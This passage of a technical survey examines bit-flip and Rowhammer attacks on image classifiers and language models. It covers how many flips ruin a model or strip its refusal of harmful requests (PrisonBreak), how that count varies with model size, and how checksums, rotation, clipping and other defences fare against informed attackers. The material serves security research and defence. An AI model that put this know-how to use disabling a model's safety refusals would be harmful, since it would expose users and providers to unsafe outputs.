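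Keeping a fine-tuned version of an open model private therefore offers limited protection. A lightly fine-tuned version will often be closer to its public source than Llama 2 chat is to Vicuna, so an attack could transfer at least as well, though nobody has measured this across a range of fine-tuned models. Heavy retraining would make transfer harder. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal on its own. According to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), as few as ten adversarial training examples can remove it, and Wei and colleagues found that freezing the weights most important for refusal prevented this only when the fine-tuning changes were minor.

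### An experiment that would isolate alignment training

To test whether alignment training raises the number of flips needed to undo refusal, researchers would have to vary only the alignment training. They could train three versions of one pre-trained model: one with SFT only, one with SFT and DPO, and one with SFT and RLHF. They would have to train every version on the same harmful requests equally often, because otherwise the amount of refusal training would vary too. They could vary that amount deliberately in a further set of versions.

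The experiment should attack each version using the same search, number format and judge, and count the flips needed to reach fixed success rates, such as 50% and 80%, without stopping at 25 flips. Repeating the training with different random seeds and the search with different requests would show how much the counts vary by chance. Including a version trained for deeper alignment would test whether spreading refusal over more tokens makes it harder to remove.

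Coalson and colleagues must already have searched the SFT-only version of Tulu-3-8B to find the flips they transferred, but they do not report how many flips that version took. Reporting that number would be an easy first step. Setting it beside the 13 flips for the finished model would give the closest available comparison of two alignment stages in the same model.

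## How the number of flips changes with model size

Larger models do not consistently take more bit flips to attack, and published claims about size conflict. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan and colleagues conclude that small language models are more vulnerable than large ones. Coalson and colleagues found no conclusive pattern with size when they attacked the refusal behavior of ten models. In *SBFA*, Guo and colleagues write that vulnerability depends on more than scale.

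These papers measure four different things. Tolerance is how much accuracy a model keeps after many flips, usually at random positions. The minimum count is the smallest number of targeted flips that an attack needs. The number of critical bits is how many bits would each ruin the model if flipped alone. Search time is the computing time needed to find the right bits. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. If 50 of a model's 100 billion bits are critical, a thousand random flips will almost certainly miss all of them, but an attacker who has found one can ruin the model with a single flip.

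### Minimum counts in image classifiers

ResNet-20, 32, 44 and 56 differ only in their number of layers, so they make a good test of the effect of model size. Rakin and colleagues attacked all four on CIFAR-10 with progressive bit search, using three integer formats. The table gives the median number of flips that pushed accuracy below 11%, with the range over five trials in brackets.

| Network | Weights | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit |
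|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 10 (7–17) | 11 (8–13) | 7 (7–12) |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | 12 (8–31) | 12 (9–23) | 14 (10–17) |
| ResNet-44 | 0.66 million | 11 (6–22) | 15 (13–17) | 15 (14–50) |
| ResNet-56 | 0.85 million | 18 (16–22) | 17 (16–21) | 21 (9–24) |

The median number of flips rises with depth in all three formats, apart from one small reversal, although the 8-bit medians look erratic on their own. If depth made no difference and the formats were independent, medians this close to sorted order would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. The formats are probably not fully independent, so the real odds are less extreme, but the trend is still fairly convincing. The largest network has roughly three times as many weights as the smallest, and its median is 1.5 to 3 times as high.

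The trend does not continue on ImageNet.

| Network (8-bit) | Weights | Median flips |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 11 |
| AlexNet | 61.1 million | 17 |

Rakin and colleagues point out that the larger ResNets took fewer flips. But a difference of two flips between medians of five trials means little when the count for a single CIFAR-10 network ranged from 6 to 22. ResNet-50 also uses a different kind of block than the two smaller ResNets. AlexNet, the largest of the four networks, took the most flips, but this may not be because of its size, since it also lacks skip connections.

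The paper that introduced the first Rowhammer attack on quantised models tested width instead of depth by doubling the width of ResNet-20, which roughly quadruples the number of weights. The ordinary version fell to 10.9% accuracy after 21 flips, while the wider one was still at 14.2% after 30. Across different architectures, the attack took between 2 and 24 flips, and the number did not follow model size. VGG-16 took 13 flips, fewer than ResNet-20, although it has about 500 times as many weights.

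Adding layers or channels to one design seems to slightly increase the number of flips an attack needs. Across different designs, architecture affects this number so much that it hides any effect of size.

### When one flip is enough

In language models, the minimum number of flips is often too low to reveal a trend with size. Guo and colleagues needed only one flip in every BF16 model they tested, from 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Since an attack needs at least one flip, the count would be the same even if the largest model were far more fragile than the smallest. The result does show that size gave no protection within this range, because protection would have raised the count.

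When Guo and colleagues changed only the integers in the 8-bit versions, one flip was still enough to ruin all four Qwen3 models on MMLU. On SST-2, the model with 4 billion weights took three flips and the others took one. Gemma3-12B, from another family, took five flips on MMLU and seven on SST-2. The most resistant models were in the middle of the size range, and the largest was as easy to ruin as the smallest. *BitHydra* similarly needed only one to four flips to make models with 1.5 to 16 billion weights produce endless answers.

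Comparing vision models with language models is even less informative, because the number formats and the attackers' goals differ as well as the model sizes. Qwen3-14B has more than 1,000 times as many weights as ResNet-18 and took one flip instead of 13, but the 13 flips were in 8-bit integers, and a floating-point ResNet-18 can also fail after a single flip. Coalson and colleagues say that their attack on refusal takes up to 40 times fewer flips than earlier attacks on much smaller vision models, but those attacks had other goals.

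### Critical bits from 1.7 to 14 billion weights

The number of critical bits can keep changing after the minimum number of flips has reached one. The table shows how many critical bits Guo and colleagues found in the Qwen3 models. "Integers only" means that the attack could not change the floating-point numbers that remain in an 8-bit model.

| Format and test | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
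| BF16, MMLU | 53 | 15 | 38 | 40 |
| BF16, SST-2 | 62 | 15 | 30 | 37 |
| INT8, integers only, MMLU | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| INT8, integers only, SST-2 | 31 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| INT8, all numbers, MMLU | 62 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| INT8, all numbers, SST-2 | 31 | 15 | 4 | 6 |

The BF16 counts fall and then rise. The smallest model has the most critical bits in every row except the one where all four models are equal, but the other three models follow no consistent order.

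The search tested only 100 candidate bits per model, so a count of 53 means that 53 of those 100 were critical, in a model with about 27 billion bits. The count cannot exceed 100, even if a model has thousands of critical bits. It also depends on how well the ranking works for each model, and it cannot be converted into a share of all bits.

The smallest model also started closer to the 25% threshold. On MMLU in BF16, Qwen3-1.7B scored 53% and Qwen3-14B scored 77% before any flips, so the larger model had to lose 52 percentage points instead of 28 to fall below the threshold.

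The number of critical bits varies about as much among models of nearly the same size as among models of very different sizes. On MMLU in BF16, Qwen2.5-7B had 8 critical bits, Qwen3-8B had 38 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 52. Guo and colleagues are therefore right that size does not determine the number. However, their example does not support their claim that larger models do not necessarily have more critical bits, because they compare Qwen3-4B, which had 15, with the larger Qwen3-14B, which had 40. Qwen3-1.7B is a better example because it had 53, more than either of these larger models.

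Testing random bits one at a time would give a fairer estimate. Hong and colleagues tested floating-point image classifiers this way and found that about half of the parameters were vulnerable, by a looser definition, in nearly every model. The number of dangerous bits therefore grew roughly in proportion to model size. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for a series of language models.

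### Refusal in small and large versions of a model

Coalson and colleagues attacked two sizes of one model from each of four families. The table compares their attack, PrisonBreak, with the older bit-flip attack they adapted to remove refusal.

| Family | Sizes | PrisonBreak: flips | PrisonBreak: success | Older attack: flips | Older attack: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B | 25, 18 | 86.8%, 85.5% | 11, 25 | 38.4%, 54.1% |
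| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | 20, 18 | 86.8%, 98.1% | 8, 2 | 89.3%, 45.9% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 7B, 13B | 12, 20 | 93.1%, 90.6% | 2, 12 | 69.8%, 63.2% |
| Qwen2 | 1.5B, 7B | 25, 25 | 80.5%, 93.1% | 23, 2 | 76.1%, 81.8% |

With PrisonBreak, the larger model took fewer flips than the smaller one in two families, more in another, and the same number in a fourth. Llama 2 was one of the families where the larger model took fewer, but the older attack used more than twice as many flips in the larger Llama 2 model as in the smaller one. This reversal between search methods suggests that model size does not have a strong effect on the number of flips.

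For Qwen2, the searches on both model sizes stopped at the limit of 25 flips, but the success rate was 12.6 percentage points higher in the larger model, which suggests that it was easier to attack.

The best evidence comes from Llama 3, which has the widest range of sizes. The 70B model has almost nine times as many weights as the 8B model, yet PrisonBreak needed two fewer flips and succeeded more often. To save time, Coalson and colleagues also tested only a tenth as many candidate weights per layer in the 70B model, a reduction that lowered the success rate on Llama-2-7B from 86.8% to 73.6%. This is one run on one pair of models, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra weights make refusal harder to disable.

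In a smaller comparison, however, the larger model needed more flips. Zahran and colleagues reached the same success rate in FP16 with 9 flips in Llama-3.2-3B and 13 in Llama-3-8B, but those models come from different releases.

### Equal counts are unequal densities

Yan and colleagues make the strongest claim that size protects a model. They flipped between 50 and 10,000 bits in models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. After 5,000 flips, the model with 1.5 billion weights had an accuracy of 0.048, and the one with 70 billion had an accuracy of 0.584. The paper's abstract calls this a negative correlation between size and robustness, but the correlation in these results is positive.

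Yan and colleagues compare targeted bit flips with random ones elsewhere in the paper, but they do not say which kind they used to compare model sizes. The experiment would measure only tolerance if the flips were random, but it would also measure how well their search works on each model if the flips were targeted.

The amount of damage does not show whether the flips were targeted or random. Five thousand flips in a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion weights is less than one in a million bits. *Rotated Robustness* used a density more than 300 times as high on OPT-125M, and the model stayed close to normal in most trials, which suggests that the five thousand flips were targeted. But quantised files also contain floating-point scales. In the 4-bit layout that Yan and colleagues used for their hardware test, most blocks of 256 weights have two FP16 scales, so about one bit in 576 is the top exponent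 bit of a scale. Five thousand random flips would hit about nine of those bits, which might be enough to ruin a model.

5,000 flips affect a much smaller share of a large model than of a small one. The table shows the four published results as flips relative to model size.

| Model | Flips | Weights per flip | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 5,000 | 0.3 million | 4.8% |
| 7B | 5,000 | 1.4 million | 15.3% |
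| 7B | 500 | 14 million | 40.7% |
| 70B | 5,000 | 14 million | 58.4% |

With the same number of flips, the 70-billion-parameter model is 43 percentage points more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter model, but with the same density of flips, its lead is only 18 points. Some of that remaining lead probably existed before any flips, because larger models usually start with higher accuracy. For example, if the undamaged 7-billion and 70-billion models had scored 60% and 80%, they would have lost similar shares of their original accuracy, 32% and 27%.

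A short calculation shows why density matters. If a model has *B* bits, of which *K* are critical, then *N* random flips hit an average of

*N* × *K* / *B*

critical bits. In the OPT-125M trials, about 200,000 random flips ruined the model one time in 20, which fits an estimate of 180 critical bits. Now suppose that a model ten times as large also has 180 critical bits. The same 200,000 flips would ruin it in only one trial in 200, although it has just as many weak points. At equal density it would receive two million flips, and the risk would again be one in 20.

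If the number of critical bits grows in proportion to model size, as it did in the floating-point image classifiers, the same number of random flips would carry the same risk at every size. Flipping the same fraction of bits would then be more dangerous for larger models, because more of their critical bits would be hit.

How to compare models of different sizes depends on what causes the flips. Natural memory errors occur at some rate per gigabyte, so a larger model has more of them. An attacker may be able to make only a fixed number of flips, but a larger model also occupies more memory cells that Rowhammer can flip. At the flip rate in *GPUHammer*, a 16-bit model with 8 billion weights occupies about 256 such cells on average, compared with 0.2 for an 8-bit ResNet-18.

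Average accuracy can also mislead. An average of 40.7% could mean that every trial did moderate damage or, as with OPT-125M, that some trials ruined the model and others hardly affected it. The chance of a collapse is more useful to a provider than the average.

*SANAI* tested ten 8-bit language models, ranging from 82 million to 13 billion weights, with random errors at equal densities. Without protection, all of them performed no better than guessing at every error rate tested. The rates went up to 12% of all bits, 400 times the density in the OPT-125M trials, so the test was probably too harsh to reveal differences in tolerance. Perplexity was worse in the models with fewer than 3 billion weights, but the number format also changed with size. Models below 7 billion weights used one scale for a whole weight matrix, while the larger ones used a separate scale for each channel. A single scale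 must fit the largest weight in the matrix, so a flipped top bit can cause a larger error in a channel of small weights than it would if that channel had its own scale.

### What the search costs

Guo and colleagues found that their search for a single fatal flip, timed on one A100 GPU, took little longer in a 14-billion-parameter model than in a much smaller one.

| Step | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-14B |
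|---|---|---|
| Loading the model and data | 50 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Computing gradients | 23 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Ranking candidates | 75 seconds | 138 seconds |
| Testing 100 candidates | 559 seconds | 788 seconds |
| Total | 708 seconds | 1,069 seconds |

The larger model has more than eight times as many weights, but the search took only 1.5 times as long. Testing the candidates took 1.4 times as long, about the same as the increase in layers, from 28 to 40. The search processed one example at a time, so the fixed overhead of starting each layer's calculations probably took up most of the time. Search time should grow faster with size in models large enough to keep the GPU busy, so it would be risky to extend the 1.5 ratio to much larger models.

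Larger models also require more memory to attack. Storing every weight and its gradient at 16 bits each takes 4 bytes per weight, or about 59 gigabytes for Qwen3-14B, which fits on an 80-gigabyte A100. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 280 gigabytes, or at least four such GPUs, unless the attacker processed the gradients in parts.

Removing a model's refusals takes far more computation, because the attacker has to find many flips in sequence and check that the model still works. Coalson and colleagues estimated that finding 25 flips in Llama-2-7B with a basic search would take about 177 days on one A40 GPU. Testing fewer weights and bits cut the estimate to about 9 days, or roughly 9 hours per flip.

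The compute needed for this kind of search should grow faster than the number of weights. Each round tests candidates in every layer, so a model with more layers needs more tests, and each test takes longer on a larger model. From Llama-3-8B to Llama-3-70B, the number of transformer blocks rises from 32 to 80 and the compute per test rises almost ninefold, so a round takes about 22 times as much compute. That explains why Coalson and colleagues reduced the search on the 70B model.

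Size therefore protects a model more by increasing the computation needed to find which bits to flip than by increasing the number of flips, but this protection is weak. The attacker searches a private copy, can use several GPUs, and can reuse the result against every server that runs the same weights.

### Other influences on the count

Several choices in an experiment change the count or the success rate even when the model stays the same.

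| What differs | Model | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Gemma3-12B, ruined on MMLU | 1 flip in BF16, 5 in INT8 integers |
| Goal | ResNet-18, 8-bit | 13 flips to ruin it, 32.6 to label every image "goose" |
| Threshold | Llama-2-7B, refusal | 10 flips for 62.9% success, 25 for 86.8% |
| Search budget | Llama-2-7B, refusal | 73.6% success with the smallest budget, 95.0% with the largest |

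Most of these effects are at least as large as the differences between small and large versions of a model. Studies usually differ in several of these ways at once, so plotting published flip counts against model size would produce a meaningless curve.

The amount of training may also matter. Within a model family, small models are often trained on about as much text as large ones, so they get more training per weight. If long training makes a network more fragile, this extra training, rather than their size, could explain why small models seem weak.

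### A scaling law for a different kind of fault

There is some evidence that long training has this effect. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained thousands of language models with up to about a billion weights and tested them on simulated faulty hardware that randomly dropped blocks of four weights from its calculations, with different blocks each time. When conventionally trained models ran with these faults, more training data helped them less than usual, and at high fault rates it sometimes made them worse. McCourt and colleagues suggest a link to super weights, because other researchers have found that these become more numerous as training continues.

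Conventional models followed no stable scaling law at high fault rates. Models that had experienced the same faults during training did follow one. For a model with *N* weights, McCourt and colleagues define *η* as the size of an ordinary model that performs equally well on perfect hardware. The share of the model that does useful work is then *η*/*N*. Apart from a term that was negligible at the sizes tested, they found

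ln(*η*/*N*) = −*c*₀ − *c*₁*n* + *c*₂*n*², with *n* = ln(*N*/*N*₀),

where *N*₀ is a reference size of 40 million weights and the constants *c*₀, *c*₁ and *c*₂ depend on the fault rate. The useful share first shrinks as models grow. Past a certain size the squared term takes over and the share rises again, so larger models cope better with the faults.

This law does not predict how many bit flips an attacker needs. Dropping a weight usually disturbs a model far less than flipping one of the weight's high exponent bits. The dropped blocks were also chosen at random, and a model that withstands random faults may still have a few critical bits. Finally, the law applies only to models trained with faults, and ordinary language models are not trained that way.

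No published experiment supports a scaling law for bit-flip attacks. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that deeper versions of one small design need somewhat more flips, but larger language models show no such rise. The largest model in these experiments, with 70 billion weights, stopped refusing harmful requests after 18 flips.

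## Defences in the model and in the serving software

Some cloud providers leave ECC off, and GPUThor bypassed it on one card, so researchers have also looked for defences in software. Some make the weights less sensitive to flips, some limit the damage a flip can do, some detect changed weights, and some repair the model afterwards. Most of them work against the attacks their developers tried, but several have failed against an informed attacker, who knows about the defence and searches for flips that succeed despite it.

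### Training against flips

The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the trainer repeatedly attacks the network and adjusts its weights until it answers correctly under attack. Rakin and colleagues tried this with bit flips in 2019, without consistent success.

The failure probably has two causes. The attacker searches the finished network, and many different sets of bits will ruin it, so a network trained to survive one set remains vulnerable to the others. Training also cannot change what a flip does to a stored number. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by half the range, whatever its value.

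### Clustered and binary weights

Half the range is far larger than most weights, because the largest weight in a layer sets the scale and most of the others are much smaller. If an 8-bit weight is stored as 10, flipping its top bit makes it −118, a change of almost 13 times its size. *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) proposes two ways of training a network so that flips cause smaller relative changes.

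The first uses binary weights. Every weight in a layer is either +*a* or −*a* and is stored in one bit, so a flip reverses the sign and changes the weight by twice its size. The second, piece-wise clustering, is a milder version that keeps the 8-bit format. A penalty during training pulls the positive weights towards one common value and the negative weights towards another. If the common value is stored as 64, flipping the top bit gives −64, again a change of twice the weight's size.

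With the defences of He and colleagues, progressive bit search needed 19.3 times as many flips to push ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 11%, and 480.1 times as many for VGG-11.

Clustering and binary weights hindered other attacks much less than they hindered progressive bit search. The stealthy attack in *T-BFA*, which makes the network assign images of one class to another, needed about twice as many flips against clustering and five times as many against binary weights, but it still succeeded more than 97% of the time with at most a few dozen flips. Progressive bit search was probably too lenient a test. Even on unprotected networks, it can miss much smaller sets of damaging flips, so a defence can obstruct that search without making the network equally hard to attack by other means.

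*Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) found a similar pattern for an attack that changes the label of one image. Clustering raised the average number of flips per attack on CIFAR-10 from about 5.6 to 18.9, but the attack still succeeded every time. Making the network wider also helped, though less than clustering did. Clustering lowered the undamaged network's accuracy from 92.16% to 91.01%. Binary weights usually lower accuracy more, because each weight has only two possible values.

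Binary weights compare better with clustering when the attack runs on real memory. The Rowhammer attack in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) could flip no more bits than the number of memory pages the model occupied. Binary weights shrink the model, which reduces the number of flips available, and they also raise the number needed. Sixty-five flips were not enough to plant a backdoor in the binary network. According to the paper, this protection may not hold against faults without the same physical limits. Clustering leaves the model's size unchanged, and it failed to protect a ResNet-32 from either a loss of accuracy or targeted errors.

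Language models whose weights can take only a few values also resist attack, as *AttentionBreaker* found with BitNet. But a provider cannot simply convert an existing model to this format. The provider would have to retrain the model to work with such coarse weights, which is expensive for a model with billions of weights.

### Spreading out the effect of a corrupted weight

*Rotated Robustness* describes a way to defend language models without retraining them. A corrupted weight does the most harm when it multiplies a value from one of the few activation channels that have extreme values. The defence mixes each of these channels with many ordinary ones, so that no single weight multiplies the whole extreme value.

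Suppose a neuron has the inputs 6 and 0 and the weights 0.5 and 0.3, so its output is 3. The defence replaces each pair of inputs (*a*, *b*) with

((*a* + *b*)/√2, (*a* − *b*)/√2),

which turns 6 and 0 into 4.24 and 4.24. It mixes the weights in the same way, into 0.57 and 0.14, and the output is still 3. If a flip now changes the first weight by 0.5, the output changes by 2.1. Without the mixing it would have changed by 3.

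Repeating the step spreads the value further. After *k* rounds, an input *x* contributes |*x*|/√(2ᵏ) to each of 2ᵏ mixed inputs. In OPT-125M, nine rounds reduce an extreme value of 6 to about 0.27 in each of 512 channels, and an error of 0.5 in one weight then changes that value's contribution to the output by about 0.13. The total error can be larger, because the contributions of several large inputs can add up.

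For a whole layer with activations **X** and weights **W**, the calculation is

**XW** = (**XQ**)(**Q**ᵀ**W**),

where **Q** is a rotation, so **QQ**ᵀ leaves everything unchanged. The provider computes **Q**ᵀ**W** once, rounds it to 8 bits and stores it in place of **W**. The server applies **Q** to the activations during inference. To save time, the most sensitive channels get the most mixing.

The paper tested the defence against progressive bit search on eight models with 125 million to 14 billion weights. Without protection, perplexity passed 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With the defence, it passed 100 after 79 flips in OPT-125M and 99 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and stayed below 100 for all 100 flips in the other six models. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 71.5% on four MMLU subjects after 100 flips, close to its undamaged score.

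Most of this protection comes from rotation in general. QuaRot, a rotation developed to make quantisation more accurate, protected the five largest models just as well. It protected the three smallest less well, and they failed after 40, 43 and 80 flips. A provider that already rotates its weights for quantisation may therefore have much of this protection.

The defence also prevented collapses from random flips in Qwen2.5-7B. Perplexity rose above 100 in 34 of 1,000 trials without protection and in none with it. In the other three models tested, only one or two unprotected trials in 1,000 collapsed, too few to show a difference.

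In the main test, the attacker had access to the rotated weights and their gradients and ran a new progressive bit search on them, which is a fair test of the stored model. But progressive bit search may be too weak an attack for testing language models, since *AttentionBreaker* found far more damaging bits when Wang and colleagues compared the two on Llama-2-7B.

In a second test, the attacker had full knowledge of the rotation and tried to recreate the error caused by one known fatal flip in each of three models. This took between 1,906 and 12,197 bit changes. The paper does not present these figures as the minimum for a successful attack, because an informed attacker could look for a new error that needs fewer changes. The protection covers only the 8-bit integers in the main weight matrices. Scales, normalisation weights, the tables that turn tokens into vectors and the data that define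 the rotation remain exposed.

The table gives the runtime overhead measured in the paper for four models on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. Forget and Rewire (FaR) is an older defence that spreads an important weight's role across less useful weights, and RADAR uses checksums.

| Defence | Extra storage | Extra time to read a prompt | Extra time to generate a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaR | 1.4% | 149% to 759% | 51% to 221% |
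| RADAR | 0.05% | 2% to 5% | −1% to 131% |
| QuaRot | 0.02% to 0.10% | 14% to 68% | 4% to 15% |
| Rotated Robustness | 0.10% to 0.58% | 5% to 14% | 0.5% to 10% |

The team that developed the new defence also wrote the GPU versions of the competing defences for this comparison. FaR and RADAR were originally designed for smaller models on other hardware. Better implementations could narrow the gap.

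### Defences against the removal of refusal

Mixing channels protects a model from collapse, but nobody seems to have tested whether it protects refusal. Coalson and colleagues tested four other defences against PrisonBreak, their attack on refusal. Ranger keeps activations within limits measured in normal use. Before each answer, weight clipping resets any weight outside its layer's original range to the nearest limit of that range. The other two defences come from research on harmful prompts. SafeDecoding uses a more cautious version of the model to influence which tokens the model chooses, and Intention Analysis tells the model to consider the user's intention before it answers.

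The table shows the attack's success rate against each defence, averaged over three models. Before any attack, the models gave harmful answers to about 9% of requests.

| Defence | Without the defence | Attacker unaware of it | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger | 87.2% | 87.2% | not tested |
| Weight clipping | 87.2% | 9.6% | 70.2% |
| SafeDecoding | 88.9% | 41.5% | 86.0% |
| Intention Analysis | 88.9% | 7.8% | 88.7% |

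Weight clipping and Intention Analysis appeared to stop the attack completely when the attacker did not know about them. An informed attacker regained most of the lost success against clipping and all of it against Intention Analysis. Only three models were tested, but a change from 8% to 89% is far too large to be noise. Tests with an unaware attacker are therefore very weak evidence that these defences would hold.

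Clipping kept a modest benefit of 17 percentage points, probably because it removes the most extreme weights regardless of what the attacker knows. It does not protect against SBFA, which ruins a model without creating unusually large weights. Ranger failed even against the unaware attacker. Coalson and colleagues suggest that the normal activations of language models already include such large values that Ranger's limits are too wide to help. Limiting activations had worked better in image classifiers, as Hong and colleagues found with AlexNet, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

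### What a checksum catches and misses

All of these defences leave the corrupted weights in place. Others look for the changed weights. The simplest way is to store a checksum (a short number computed from a group of weights) and recompute it later.

Take a group of four 8-bit weights: 23, −7, 5 and 12. Their sum, 33, can serve as the checksum.

| Change | Weights | Sum | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
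| None | 23, −7, 5, 12 | 33 | – |
| Top bit of the first weight | −105, −7, 5, 12 | −95 | yes |
| Top bits of the first two weights | −105, 121, 5, 12 | 33 | no |

The first flip subtracts 128 from the sum and the second adds 128, so the sum stays the same. Random errors rarely cancel like this, but an attacker can choose flips that do.

To save space, a defence may store only part of the sum. If it divides the sum by 128 and rounds down, it still catches the single top-bit flip, because the result changes from 0 to −1. It misses a flip of the lowest bit, which changes the sum from 33 to 32 and leaves the result at 0. This is a sensible compromise, since a flip in the lowest bit barely affects the model's accuracy.

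RADAR, published in 2021, uses checksums of this general kind. The version tested in *Rotated Robustness* stores two bits for each group of 512 weights and a 16-bit key for each layer. When a checksum does not match, RADAR suppresses the whole group instead of restoring the original values. An informed attacker needed two coordinated flips to reproduce each of the three fatal errors without changing the checksum. The search that ignored the checksums took longer but still raised the perplexity of all eight models above 100 within 100 flips.

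Suppressing groups also works badly when errors are dense. At three random flips per 10,000 bits, a group of 512 weights contains 1.2 flips on average, so RADAR disabled much of the model. All 1,000 trials on each of four models failed. Natural errors and Rowhammer flips are far sparser, so the result reflects the repair method more than detection.

A cryptographic hash detects the two cancelling flips that a sum misses. Like a sum, it turns a group of weights into a short number, but any change to the weights gives an unrelated result, and nobody knows a practical way to find another set of weights with the same hash. In the example above, the third row would produce a different hash even though its sum is still 33. Javaheripi and Koushanfar's HASHTAG, also from 2021, uses hash signatures to detect faults while a network is running. The strength of such a defence depends on the length of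 the hash and on whether it covers every weight, because a hash over selected layers cannot reveal a flip in the others.

### Testing the model with a fixed text

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks the weights indirectly, by running the model on a fixed text. Before deployment, the provider runs the text through the clean model, generates one token and stores the last layer's output. During service, the server repeats the run and compares the outputs. Any difference means that something in the calculation has changed. The stored reference takes less than a kilobyte, and the check also covers faults in the GPU's cache and arithmetic, which a hash of the stored weights would miss.

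A longer text tests the weights more thoroughly but takes more time. Tahmasivand and colleagues injected 500,000 random single-bit flips into each of ten models. For four of them, the table shows the share of flips detected and the extra running time when the server runs the check with every answer of up to 200 tokens.

| Model | 10-token text | 200-token text | 1,000-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
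| Llama 3.2 1B, FP32 | 84.4%, +0.8% | 96.6%, +7.7% | 98.9%, +28.9% |
| Phi-4-mini, INT8 | 96.7%, +0.6% | 99.8%, +1.4% | 99.9%, +4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BF16 | 69.1%, +0.6% | 93.6%, +4.0% | 98.1%, +17.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, FP16 | 67.0%, +0.6% | 91.1%, +1.0% | 97.7%, +3.5% |

The paper's abstract gives a detection rate above 94%, which matches the average over the ten models with a 200-token text. Five of the ten models were below that figure.

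The missed flips had no meaningful effect on perplexity. Most were in the lowest bits of a weight, where the change is so small that rounding can erase it before it reaches the last layer. Attacks usually need several large changes, which are much easier to detect. With a 200-token text, the check would miss all of five independent random flips in Llama 3.1 8B about once in a million cases. In tests on an FP8 version of Llama 3.2 3B, it caught every set of 5 to 25 flips chosen by PrisonBreak or by the method of Zahran and colleagues.

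Those attackers did not know about the check. Karamat and colleagues point out that an informed attacker could exploit the fixed text, which may leave some neurons or weights unused. For example, the model reads an entry in the table that turns tokens into vectors only when that entry's token appears in the text. Researchers have already attacked these entries with bit flips, according to *Rotated Robustness*. In a mixture-of-experts model, the check would also miss changes to any expert that receives none of the text's tokens. Rotating through several secret texts should help, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

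Exact comparison also requires the calculation to produce identical bits every time. GPUs can round differently when the batch size changes, so a provider would have to control for this to avoid false alarms.

Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that less frequent checks would still be safe, because GPUHammer needed about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip. That argument is now out of date, because GPUThor produces flips far faster.

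### Locating and repairing the damage

After detecting a fault, LM-Fix tries to repair it without reloading the model. It first clears the cache, in case the error is only in the cache. It then compares each layer's output with a stored reference to find the damaged layer. Mismatches in the output show which columns of the weight matrix are affected, and a second test with the matrix rotated 90 degrees shows which rows. The corrupted weights are where these rows and columns cross.

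To recover the original values, LM-Fix solves a set of linear equations. Suppose a layer has three weights, the test inputs are 1, 2 and 4, and the stored output is 31. If the first and third weights are known to be 5 and 3, the second must satisfy

5 + 2*w* + 12 = 31,

so *w* is 7. Each stored output provides one such equation, so restoring 50 weights takes 50 of them. LM-Fix treats the bit pattern of every weight as an integer, because rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic would prevent an exact solution.

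Storing enough equations to repair up to 50 weights per layer takes 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory. The repair was more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model. The speed matters most for small devices that would otherwise have to download the model again over a slow connection, and less for a server with a clean copy on a local disk.

BitFlipScope, by Karamat and colleagues, locates damage in two ways, depending on whether a clean copy of the model is available. With a clean copy, it runs the same inputs through both models and compares their hidden states. The first block where these clearly differ contains a fault. It then compares the parts of that block, hashes the weights in the suspect part and examines individual weights only where the hashes differ. Replacing the damaged weights restored the original accuracy in every test.

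Without a clean copy, it multiplies what one block adds to the hidden state by a factor α:

**h**ᵢ₊₁ = **h**ᵢ + α Fᵢ(**h**ᵢ).

Setting α slightly above or below 1 has little effect on a healthy block. In a damaged block, raising α amplifies the error and sharply increases the loss, while lowering α reduces the loss. BitFlipScope tries eight values of α for each block, adds up the absolute changes in the loss, and flags any block with an unusually high total. It then disables the flagged block.

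| Model (8-bit) | MMLU before | After one flip | After disabling the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

BitFlipScope found the damaged block at all four positions tested in each model. But Karamat and colleagues chose the flips with GenBFA, so all of them were highly destructive. An attack that preserves ordinary behaviour, such as PrisonBreak, would hardly change the loss on MMLU questions, so the version of BitFlipScope that works without a clean copy of the model would probably miss it. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the defence.

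### How the defences compare

The defences protect against different things, so the table cannot rank them by a single score. For clustered and binary weights, the attacker searched the protected network itself for bits to flip, which amounts to an informed test.

| Defence | Measured protection | Running cost | Result with an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered weights | about 2 times as many flips for a stealthy targeted attack | none, but retraining and 1.2 points of accuracy | attack still succeeds |
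| Binary weights | about 5 times as many flips for the same attack | none, but retraining and usually lower accuracy | attack still succeeds |
| Rotation | 79 or more flips to ruin a model, up from 2 to 18 | up to 14% more time | held in limited tests |
| Weight clipping | success on refusal down from 87% to 10% | a pass over all weights before each answer | success back to 70% |
| Intention Analysis | success on refusal down from 89% to 8% | longer prompts | success back to 89% |
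| RADAR | detects most isolated top-bit flips | up to 131% more time per token | two flips escape detection |
| LM-Fix | detects 91% to 99.8% of single flips | 1% to 8% more time | not tested |
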